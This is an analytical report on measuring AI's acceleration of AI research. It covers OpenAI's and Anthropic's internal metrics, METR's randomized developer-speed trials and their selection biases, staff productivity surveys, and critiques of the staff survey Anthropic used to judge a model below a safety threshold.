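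Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor measurements like this one, and to give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. According to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), these evaluators are separate from METR, whose researchers studied how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This shows a limit of outside checks, since the public could end up trusting the evaluators without being able to repeat their work.

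OpenAI appears to be the only other frontier developer to have published a broad measure of AI's role in the company's research, and its figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern (*Research acceleration*, 2026). It defines this as a system that works under a person's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

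OpenAI's intern is a milestone, either reached or not, whereas Anthropic reports a share. A system that "can" do a three-day task might succeed nine times in ten or one time in ten. OpenAI's definition of the intern also falls between AL3 and AL4, depending on how much direction the person gives.

OpenAI's usage figures are more precise. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked. The ratio measures running time, not results, so it doesn't mean that agents now do 3.1 ÷ 4.1, or 76%, of the research. One agent running around the clock supplies 24 ÷ 8 = 3 agent-workdays a day, whether or not it solves the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says the number shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers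 they could replace.

OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced into Epoch AI's six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. In January, most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and run monitoring. High-level planning was still a very small share of the text.

That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. A program might take 5,000 tokens and the decision to write it 50, so planning would be about 1% of the text even if agents made every decision. OpenAI has given better evidence that agents don't make every decision by stating that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

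OpenAI also saw signs of the agents' technical help outside the agents' own records. Researchers posted less in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took on those requests. One team stopped holding sessions to help researchers with their experiments because fewer people came. These observations don't rely on a model judge, though they cover only a small part of research.

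OpenAI measured how often agents finished the tasks researchers gave them. It used a model-based classifier to label outcomes and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

An intervention doesn't rule out AL4, since at that level the person may correct the agent's course. But the figure covers only successes. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks (an invented rate), they would finish fewer than 30% successfully without help. The tasks are also shorter than the "few days" in the definition of an intern, and OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. OpenAI also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may include many of the more open-ended ones.

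Rising success rates also don't show that researchers can rely on agents for longer tasks. The 80% time horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, is one measure of reliability. In this invented example, that horizon stays the same while success rates on longer tasks rise.

| Length of task for a person | Success in January | Success in July |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 80% |
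| 1 hour | 60% | 72% |
| 4–8 hours | 35% | 55% |

The 80% horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, was 15 minutes in both months, while the 50% horizon grew from between one and four hours to more than four hours. OpenAI's researchers may have given agents harder tasks within each group as the models improved, which would lower the measured success rates. The 80% horizon matters most for work that people want to hand over without checking, and even an 80% success rate may not be enough for that. A 55% chance of saving most of a day is still useful when a researcher can check the work quickly.

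## Randomized trials of developer speed

OpenAI's success rates cover only tasks researchers chose to give to agents. People tend to hand over jobs that suit AI, so comparing those jobs with the rest can be badly misleading. A programmer who uses a tool for every one-hour job and does every four-hour job without it will seem to save 75% of the time, even if the tool doesn't speed up the work.

Comparing a team before and after it adopts AI has different problems, because programmers also get to know the code better, managers set new targets and the work changes over the same period. He et al. could correct for only part of this because their developers chose how much AI to use.

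In a randomized trial, chance decides who may use AI, or which tasks people may use it for. Difficult tasks, bad days and gifted programmers then end up in both groups about equally often, and any imbalance tends to shrink as the trial grows. This includes differences that nobody measured, which researchers can't correct for afterwards. But randomization only balances the people and tasks in the trial. If the programmers who gain most from AI don't take part, the trial misses their gains.

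### Trials of code completion

Peng and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a very basic web server in JavaScript. Those who had GitHub Copilot took 56% less time. In Google's internal trial, published in 2024, engineers with AI took 21% less time on a set coding task. Each trial gave everyone the same task and timed them, so programmers gained nothing by writing more code than the task needed.

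Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that such tasks are artificial. Few programmers spend most of their time writing basic web servers, and the models had probably seen many similar ones in training. The programmers in Peng's study could also see the automatic tests their code had to pass.

Cui and colleagues instead studied everyday work at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. Across the three trials, with 4,867 developers in total, those with access to a code-completion assistant finished 26.08% more tasks, according to Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026). This figure combines the trials, whose individual results differed. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the assistant and gained more from it. If working hours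 stayed the same, each task took 1 ÷ 1.26, or 79%, of its former time, a saving of 21%, the same as in Google's trial.

These field trials counted pull requests as tasks, and a developer can complete more of them by splitting one change into two. Becker and colleagues make a similar objection to another field trial, which counted lines of code and found a 55% increase.

### METR's first trial

To time experienced developers on real work, Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. The projects were about ten years old on average and had over a million lines of code each. On average, the developers had worked on their own project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. METR paid them $150 an hour.

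Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up any likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. One job was to fix a sentence-splitting function that counted each extra exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer forecast an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The developer was assigned to work without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

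Randomly assigning each task lets the same developer work both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers matter much less. With only 16 developers, it would have been hard to tell the effect of AI from the effect of having two or three unusually fast people in one group if eight had been given AI and eight had not. Fixing the task list before the assignment also stops AI from changing what counts as a task.

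On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. They mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent. On tasks where it wasn't allowed, they could still use search engines. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

Developers reported their own working time for each task, including the time they spent on corrections after another contributor had reviewed the change. They also usually recorded their screens. The quantity that Becker and colleagues wanted to know was

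S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

so S = −50% would mean that AI halves the time. To estimate it, they fitted the equation

log T = α + β × A + δ × log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. Because of the logarithms, β measures a proportional change, so a few very long tasks don't dominate the result. If the unexplained part varies equally in both groups, S = e^β − 1. The forecast F stands in for difficulty. Developers made it before the coin flip, so the flip can't have influenced it.

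AI made the tasks take 19% longer (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but judging by the developers' own forecasts, the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group were slightly harder. The 19% estimate corrects for this.

### What the developers believed

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. On a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it but needed 119. They recorded their working times as they went. If they trusted those records, they must have thought the same job would have taken about 149 minutes (119 ÷ 0.8) without AI. They never observed how long it would have taken them without AI, and they probably misjudged it.

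The developers were much better at judging which tasks would be long than at predicting AI's effect. Their forecasts had a correlation with the actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. Becker and colleagues also described the trial in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. These outside experts were further off about AI's effect than the developers. The economists predicted that AI would reduce completion time by 39%, and the machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

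The trial doesn't explain why the developers misjudged the effect, as Nate Rush, who led it with Becker, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?*. The screen recordings offer one possible reason. Researchers labelled 143 hours of them in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output, and doing nothing visible on the screen. Waiting is restful, and one developer said he spent it on Twitter, so an hour with AI may feel shorter than an hour of typing. This is a guess, and it applies equally to surveys of laboratory staff, who also have to compare their work with AI to work they didn't do.

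### Why AI may have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and the evidence on the other ten was unclear. They warn that the trial is too small to compare many subgroups reliably, so these findings are suggestive.

Overconfidence is on the list because the developers did not have to use AI. Anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped, which should have kept the slowdown near zero, but the developers kept using it because they thought it was helping.

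They also knew their projects extremely well. AI slowed them down more on tasks they had rated as familiar and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. It seemed more useful on unfamiliar tasks. One developer had never worked with Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at steps such as saving a change, and thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. But the trial found this kind of estimate to be unreliable.

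The size of the projects caused trouble too. Developers said the AI made odd changes in distant parts of the code, which they then had to find and remove. The AI also lacked undocumented knowledge, for example that a strange-looking line had to stay because some old data depended on it.

Finally, much of the AI's output was not good enough. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it wrote. One lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting everything and solving it himself. Even when the code worked, it often missed the projects' standards. In a separate preliminary test, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of a task right, but typically left out documentation and important tests or broke style rules.

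Familiarity and project size would matter less for a researcher writing an experiment from scratch than for an engineer maintaining old training code. He et al. likewise found larger gains in newer repositories.

The ten causes with unclear effects include several that could have biased the trial.

| Possible cause | Evidence from the trial |
|---|---|
| The trial encouraged developers to overuse AI | Several said it sometimes did, but there was no clear difference between them and the others |
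| The tasks were unusual | Developers called them ordinary work, but smaller than average |
| AI tempted developers to do more on each task | They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, which could be chance, but those who reported doing more slowed down less |
| Developers left the AI tasks until they were tired | They chose the order after the coin flip, but nobody reported doing this |
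| Heavy users of AI stayed out of the trial | Nobody mentioned it during recruitment, but one developer said afterwards that they would probably not take part again |
| Developers preferred easier work to faster work | Some found AI less effort and others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor afterwards |
| First drafts written with AI were worse | Corrections after review took 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a gap that could be chance |
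| Developers lacked skill with the tools | Those new to Cursor slowed down about as much as those who had used it before |
| AI took too long to answer | Waiting took about 4% of developers' time |
| The tools used too little computing power | Cursor rarely generates more than a few thousand tokens, but neither did the tools in trials that found a speedup |

### Checks and objections

The developers' self-reported times seem to have been reliable, even though the same developers were wrong about AI's effect. On the tasks with usable recordings, the researchers measured a slowdown of 24% from the reported times and 25% from the length of the recordings.

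Review of 27 tasks was unfinished when the trial ended, so the researchers filled in average correction times. They then tested extreme assumptions by adding an hour to the unreviewed tasks in one group and nothing to those in the other, and then the reverse. The slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%. Other versions of the equation gave similar results. Most other ways of calculating the confidence interval did too, but one gave a somewhat wider interval, which could easily include zero because the main interval starts at only 2%.

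Developers used AI in only three of 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden, and didn't use it in 16.4% of recordings of tasks where it was allowed. The 19% slowdown therefore measures the effect of allowing AI, and the slowdown on tasks where developers used it could be larger. If AI had no effect on the 16.4%, the other tasks would need to take about 23% longer to produce an average of 19%.

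The developers had promised to finish every task but left 13 undone. If they had skipped the hardest of the tasks assigned without AI, the remaining ones would have looked too quick and the slowdown would have been overstated. Among developers who finished everything, the slowdown was 21%. Becker and colleagues also checked whether switching from a familiar editor to Cursor caused the slowdown, but developers who used similar editors with and without AI slowed down by 24%.

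The developers may not have learned to use the tools well, since only 44% had used Cursor before. But excluding up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI made little difference, and speed did not clearly improve over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer initially recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience finished tasks in about 25% less time with AI. After publication, a second developer reported having had more than 100 hours before the trial began, and AI had slowed that person down. With both included, the estimated effect for experienced users is roughly zero, but two people are too few to show whether skill eventually helps.

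The trial's 16 developers are a small sample, even though they completed 246 tasks. A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates what repeat trials might find if their true effects varied as much as those of trials in medicine and economics. The results could range from 55% less time to 193% more, with a 66% to 79% probability of a slowdown. This range is much wider than the trial's own confidence interval because it allows for other groups of developers and other kinds of project. Becker and colleagues also warn against generalising. They say they did not show, for example, that AI fails to speed up most developers or that future models won't speed up the ones in the trial.

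Rush also told Davison that time is only one aspect of productivity. AI might improve the code or leave the developer less tired, and the 19% figure would reflect neither. But the finished changes looked similar in quality with and without AI, and all the developers said they submitted only high-quality work.

### The second experiment

The first trial was soon out of date, because developers did most of its tasks in February and March 2025 and agents such as Claude Code and Codex spread during the rest of that year. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR started in August 2025 with the latest tools. The 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Some of these were smaller and newer than the repositories in the first trial.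 This time the developers were paid $50 an hour.

As before, developers described each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI. METR (2026) estimates that AI changed task time by −18% for returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for new developers (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither estimate establishes a speedup. *METR's developer productivity research*, a software practitioner's blog post, corrects online claims that the experiment found an 18% boost to productivity.

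If AI changes the time a task takes by a fraction S, the speed of work becomes 1 ÷ (1 + S) times what it was without AI. This ratio is the uplift on that work.

| Estimate | Change in time | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, web server | −56% | 2.27 times |
| Google's internal trial | −21% | 1.27 times |
| METR's first trial, machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 times |
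| METR's first trial, developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 times |
| METR's first trial, developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25 times |
| METR's first trial, measured | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 times (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 times (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 times (0.92 to 1.18) |

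A small percentage saving in time raises speed by about the same percentage, but a large saving raises it by much more. Saving 4% of the time makes a person about 4% faster, while saving 75% makes them four times as fast.

The evidence that AI's effect changed between the two experiments is stronger than the evidence that AI saved time in the later one. Returning developers took 0.82 times as long with AI as without it in the second experiment, compared with 1.19 times for all developers in the first, so the ratio fell by 31%. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for that drop is about 5% to 50%. The comparison is imperfect because six of the original developers did not return, and the pay and the selection of tasks had changed.

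### Tasks and people missing from the data

METR considers the second experiment an unreliable guide to AI's current effect on developer speed. The randomization still worked, but AI had become useful enough to affect which developers took part and which tasks they submitted.

Some developers refused to join or stay because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. One from the original trial said they were torn because they wanted to help but really liked AI. The lower pay probably put some people off as well. METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main reason, but it changed the pay at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

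Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours, because they would take 20 hours if randomly assigned to be done without it.

In an invented example, a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would save 4% of the time on the 80 tasks the developer submits to the trial and 75% on the 20 the developer withholds. The trial would estimate a saving of about 4%, but the saving across all 100 tasks would be about 18%.

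| Tasks | Time without AI | Time with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 submitted | 80 hours | 76.8 hours | 4% |
| 20 withheld | 20 hours | 5 hours | 75% |
| All 100 | 100 hours | 81.8 hours | 18% |

The trial measures a time saving of 4%, or 1.04 times the speed without AI, but the true saving is 18%, or 1.22 times the speed. Repeating the trial wouldn't correct this, because it would only give a more precise estimate for the same 80 tasks. The bias would be larger if the withheld tasks were longer. If each took five hours without AI, the 20 withheld tasks would take 100 hours without AI and 25 hours with it. The total for all tasks would fall from 180 hours to 101.8, a saving of 43%, but the trial would still measure 4%.

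METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds. This assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, because its developers were wrong about whether AI saved time at all. If AI would have saved 12% of the time on the 20 withheld tasks, the overall saving would be 5.6%, close to the reported 4%. METR also says that the missing tasks and people appear to be a minority, which limits the bias, though they probably include the most active users of AI.

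After tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, developers were less likely to finish those assigned without it, and one developer finished none of them. If developers tended to give up on hard tasks, the tasks they finished without AI were quicker than average, and AI looked less useful than it was.

Agents also made developers' time harder to measure. A bug fix might take an hour by hand. With an agent it might still take an hour, but the developer spends only ten minutes of it writing the request and checking the result, and works on something unrelated for the other 50. AI has then saved no time if the study measures elapsed time, and 83% if it counts only the developer's time on the fix. Neither figure is quite right, because switching between tasks slows developers down, and a developer running several agents may not know how to divide the hour between them.

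Developers mentioned two smaller problems. Some said the quality of their finished work differed when they used AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Some now favoured tasks that agents do well, so the time saved on those tasks may not match the value gained.

METR still thinks it likely, mainly because of what participants said, that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025. It describes its data as very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

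### Differences between tasks and developers

METR published the data, and *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used it to look for signs of the missing gains. If AI helps much more with some tasks than others, the data should show traces of this even though developers withheld the extreme cases.

Across the whole sample, TFD estimates that AI saved 6% of the time. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developers' expectations therefore helped somewhat to predict where AI would save more time, but the difference is small. It may also be partly luck, because TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and chose one that produced a large gap.

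TFD compared developers using a model that estimates a separate AI effect for each one but pulls the estimates towards the average. Without this adjustment, a developer who happened to get a few easy tasks with AI would seem to gain a great deal from it. The largest time saving for any developer was 25%, which means working 1.33 times as fast.

TFD then roughly estimates the effect with the missing tasks and developers included. It assumes that half of all tasks and developers are missing and that the missing ones have gains similar to the highest in the data, which gives a time saving of about 20%. TFD deliberately uses assumptions that favor large effects at each step and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. The method also can't recover gains larger than any in the data, such as the 90% saving on the job that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Anyone who believes that agents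 have made developers several times faster has to assume that such cases are common among the missing tasks, and the experiment can't show whether they are.

### Trials in which everyone uses AI

METR listed several ways to continue. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse. It could randomize people instead of tasks, so that each developer uses AI either for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hold back individual tasks, but more would decline to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR could also give everyone the same task, as Peng and colleagues did. *METR's developer productivity research* is sceptical that any controlled experiment is still practical when everyone uses AI.

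A pilot from November 2026 avoids the problem by giving every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes randomly assigning participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People who depend on AI had less reason to stay away because nobody had to give it up, and participants could not choose their task.

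Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the result that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Counting active hours removes some of the confusion over time spent waiting for agents. The researchers call the note an unpolished update that has had less review than METR's full research.

The 1.8-fold speedup isn't directly comparable to the earlier results, because it measures Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 rather than against working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made these participants 1.2 times as fast as they would be alone, Fable 5 would make them about 1.2 × 1.8 = 2.2 times as fast, assuming that both ratios hold for the same work. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down to 0.84 of their own speed, Fable 5 would make them only 1.5 times as fast as they would be alone. Like the earliest trials, the pilot is also limited by its use of one chosen task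 to represent a researcher's whole job. That task, making a script run faster, has a clear numerical score, and models do best on that kind of work.

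## What laboratory staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic's employees estimated their own speedup at about 1.5 times in August 2025 and about 12 times in October 2026. Peng and colleagues found one of the largest gains in a randomized trial, 2.27 times, for writing a simple web server. Staff estimates cover real research work, which trials have struggled to measure, but they depend on people's impressions and on the exact question asked.

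### Anthropic's surveys, 2025 to 2026

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, 53 of whom were also interviewed. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and thought it made them 50% more productive. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% gain in productivity. About one in seven said they had more than doubled their productivity, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

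Most of the reported gain seems to have come from using Claude on more of the work. By Amdahl's law, if speeding up 59% of a job makes the whole job 1.5 times faster, that 59% goes about 2.3 times faster. The figures staff recalled for the year before imply a speedup of about 2.5 times on the work done with Claude. The models improved a good deal in that year, so either staff had begun giving Claude harder work or their guesses are too rough to show the improvement.

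Staff also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without it. Since they used Claude for 59% of their work, this extra work made up about 16% of everything they did. If an employee's output rose from 100 units to 150, about 24 of the 150 were extra work such as data dashboards, documentation and exploratory experiments. Productivity rose by 50% if this work is included and by 26% if it is excluded.

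Anthropic collected 68 of the answers through posts in Slack channels, where people with strong opinions about Claude were probably the most likely to reply. The other 64 came from 207 people it messaged directly. Nobody answered anonymously, and Anthropic acknowledges that employees may have overpraised the company's own product. It also points out that the conditions that slowed developers in METR's first trial resemble those of the tasks its staff avoid giving to Claude. That defence assumes people can tell when AI will slow them down, but the developers in METR's trial could not.

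In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams to estimate their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much.

By October, informal Slack polls and interviews gave a productivity figure of about 12 for people using the company's most capable internal model. The Indian Express describes this as the average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, while Infobae gives 12 as the upper limit. METR, which reported the polls, considered them very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

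| Date | Who answered | AI model | Reported productivity, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, recalled a year later | 132 engineers and researchers | Claude models of the time | 1.2 times, on average |
| August 2025 | The same people | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 1.5 times, on average |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff | Mythos Preview | About 4 times, median |
| Mid-2026 | Staff in informal polls | Mythos 5 | About 6 times, implied by the October figure |
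| October 2026 | Staff in informal polls | Best internal model | About 12 times |

The figures 1.2 and 12 come from different people and different questions, and they are different kinds of average. If nine people answer 4 and a tenth answers 84, for example, the median is 4 and the mean is 12. *wunan's shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a smaller gap from an earlier Anthropic survey, in which a group of heavy users had a median of 2 and a mean of more than 3.

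By Amdahl's law, an engineer can do the same work 12 times faster only if the tasks that AI hasn't sped up took at most a twelfth of the working day before AI, or 40 minutes out of eight hours. Meetings alone could take longer than that. A fourfold gain is easier to believe, because those tasks could have taken up to two hours.

### One engineer and five correct answers

Surveys disagree partly because people compare their work with different baselines. Suppose an engineer's 40-hour week without AI consists of 24 hours of coding and 16 hours of planning, reviewing and meetings. With last year's AI, the coding took 12 hours, so the same work took 28 hours in total. With this year's AI, the coding takes 4 hours and the total is 20. The engineer could report working 2 times as fast as without AI, or 1.4 times as fast as last year.

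The engineer spends the 20 free hours on dashboards and cleanup that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The team values this extra work about as much as 20 hours of the engineer's normal work.

| What the engineer estimates | Calculation | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of coding, compared with no AI | 24 ÷ 4 | 6 |
| Time that everything done this week would have taken without AI | (40 + 120) ÷ 40 | 4 |
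| Speed on the normal list, compared with no AI | 40 ÷ 20 | 2 |
| Value of the week's work, compared with no AI | (40 + 20) ÷ 40 | 1.5 |
| Speed on the normal list, compared with last year's AI | 28 ÷ 20 | 1.4 |

The engineer could truthfully give any of these answers.

Anthropic's March poll was meant to get the third answer, because it limited the comparison to projects people would have worked on anyway. But respondents could still count a new dashboard for an existing project. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may be thinking of the tasks they do now that they have AI. That would give the second answer, which is 4 in the example, instead of the third, which is 2.

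A single side project can have the same effect. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If those four hours are a tenth of the week, the person's overall speedup is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times, even if AI didn't help with any other work.

### A survey that asked about value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. The median reported speedup was 3 times. Three questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2. One asked how many months it would have taken to deliver last month's value without AI, and another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement.

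METR had expected two of its questions about value to get roughly equivalent answers, but the answers differed meaningfully, so part of any survey result may come from the wording. The trend over time avoids this problem because METR asked the same question about three dates. Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027, though they may have misremembered 2025.

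METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have corrected, or overcorrected, for the gap between felt and measured speed in METR's trials. They may also do work that AI helps with less.

METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. These cases make very high answers, such as those in Anthropic's October polls, harder to take literally, though the people METR examined used weaker models.

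METR's sample also has weaknesses, since only about 2% of the people it emailed responded and many other participants came from its staff's professional networks. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, and ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the individuals themselves. Managers can compare several people's work, but they may be just as impressed by a rising volume of code.

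### Anthropic's case for the fourfold figure

Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat smaller than the 4 times its staff reported at the median. It says many people may not have thought carefully about biases or the details of the question, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate AI's effect. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they were actually 0.84 times as fast. If Anthropic's staff overestimated in the same proportion, their true gain would be about 2.7 times, though there is no strong reason to expect the same proportion from different people with newer tools.

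Anthropic still finds the claim plausible because it fits the company's other observations, including the eightfold rise in merged code. It also sees a significant fraction of its technical staff doing their core work several times faster than they could without AI. One employee said that people have the ideas and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before.

The rise in code is the strongest of these observations because it doesn't rely on anyone's memory, though it overstates the productivity gain. Kwa used it to estimate a gain of more than 2x. A true figure between 2x and 4x would fit both the code data and Anthropic's own caution. Neither limit is firm, because the lower one would fall if the code were less useful and the upper one could rise if AI helped more with work outside coding.

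### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

In September 2026, OpenAI reported only that many employees had a broad impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress". For its November update, it asked researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the sample as 101 research employees.

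A trade can be turned into a multiple. Suppose a team's research output is proportional to

C^(1 − a) × (u × L)^a

where C is computing power, L is the number of people, u is the uplift from agents, and a is how heavily output depends on people. If a team would accept losing up to 40% of its people, then 0.6 × u = 1 and u is about 1.67, whatever the value of a. Losing up to 30% of its computing power gives 0.7^(1 − a) × u^a = 1. Both answers fit an uplift of 1.67 if a is about 0.41, so they are consistent with each other if people matter slightly less than computing power.

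By the same reasoning, a team that agents had made four times as productive should be willing to lose 75% of its people, and one made 12 times as productive should be willing to lose 92%. OpenAI's researchers were much less willing than that. This may be partly because the two companies' staff use different models, and because people dislike naming colleagues to give up, even hypothetically. OpenAI's staff also still thought that people were better than agents at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing.

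They also credited people with most of the key ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models. Researchers working on post-training and safety attributed all the main ideas to people. Some pretraining specialists said they had developed ideas together with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another was confident that they knew better than AI which ideas deserved attention, but was not confident that this would last long.

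In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, and some offered more than their whole estimated salary. METR considers these hypothetical offers weak evidence. It suggests actually taking the tools away from some respondents, with a known probability, so that people have a reason to answer carefully.

Spending is a less hypothetical sign of value. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. If OpenAI valued the computing at list price and spent it sensibly, the agents would have to add the output of about two more researchers, an uplift of about 3. But the computing presumably costs OpenAI less than list price, and researchers who don't pay the bill have little reason to stop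 using AI when the cost exceeds the benefit.

### Sixteen employees and a safety threshold

Anthropic has also used a staff survey to argue that one of its models was not too capable. Its February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model scored too close to the top of most of the company's usual tests for them to settle the question, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains.

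The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The most sceptical available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered estimates as different as 1% and 49%. Even if all 16 respondents had chosen it, the risk could still have been almost anything below 50%.

Five of the 16 at first chose a different answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In the summary of its original review,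 METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR removed the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct this.

Contacting only those five could bias the result even if every conversation was fair. If three of the other 11 had also misread the question and would have given a more worrying answer if asked about it, nobody would have found out. Employees may also feel more pressure in a private conversation than in a survey. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think the pressure was strong.

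METR thought that the questionnaire's wording could also lead employees to understate what the model could do. Anthropic called it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after one of the AI Safety Levels in its policy, and told employees at the start that it was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. In the table with the key question, Anthropic asked which abilities of an entry-level researcher "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

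The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked 15 employees at random and all had answered "unlikely", up to about 18% of their colleagues could plausibly have disagreed.

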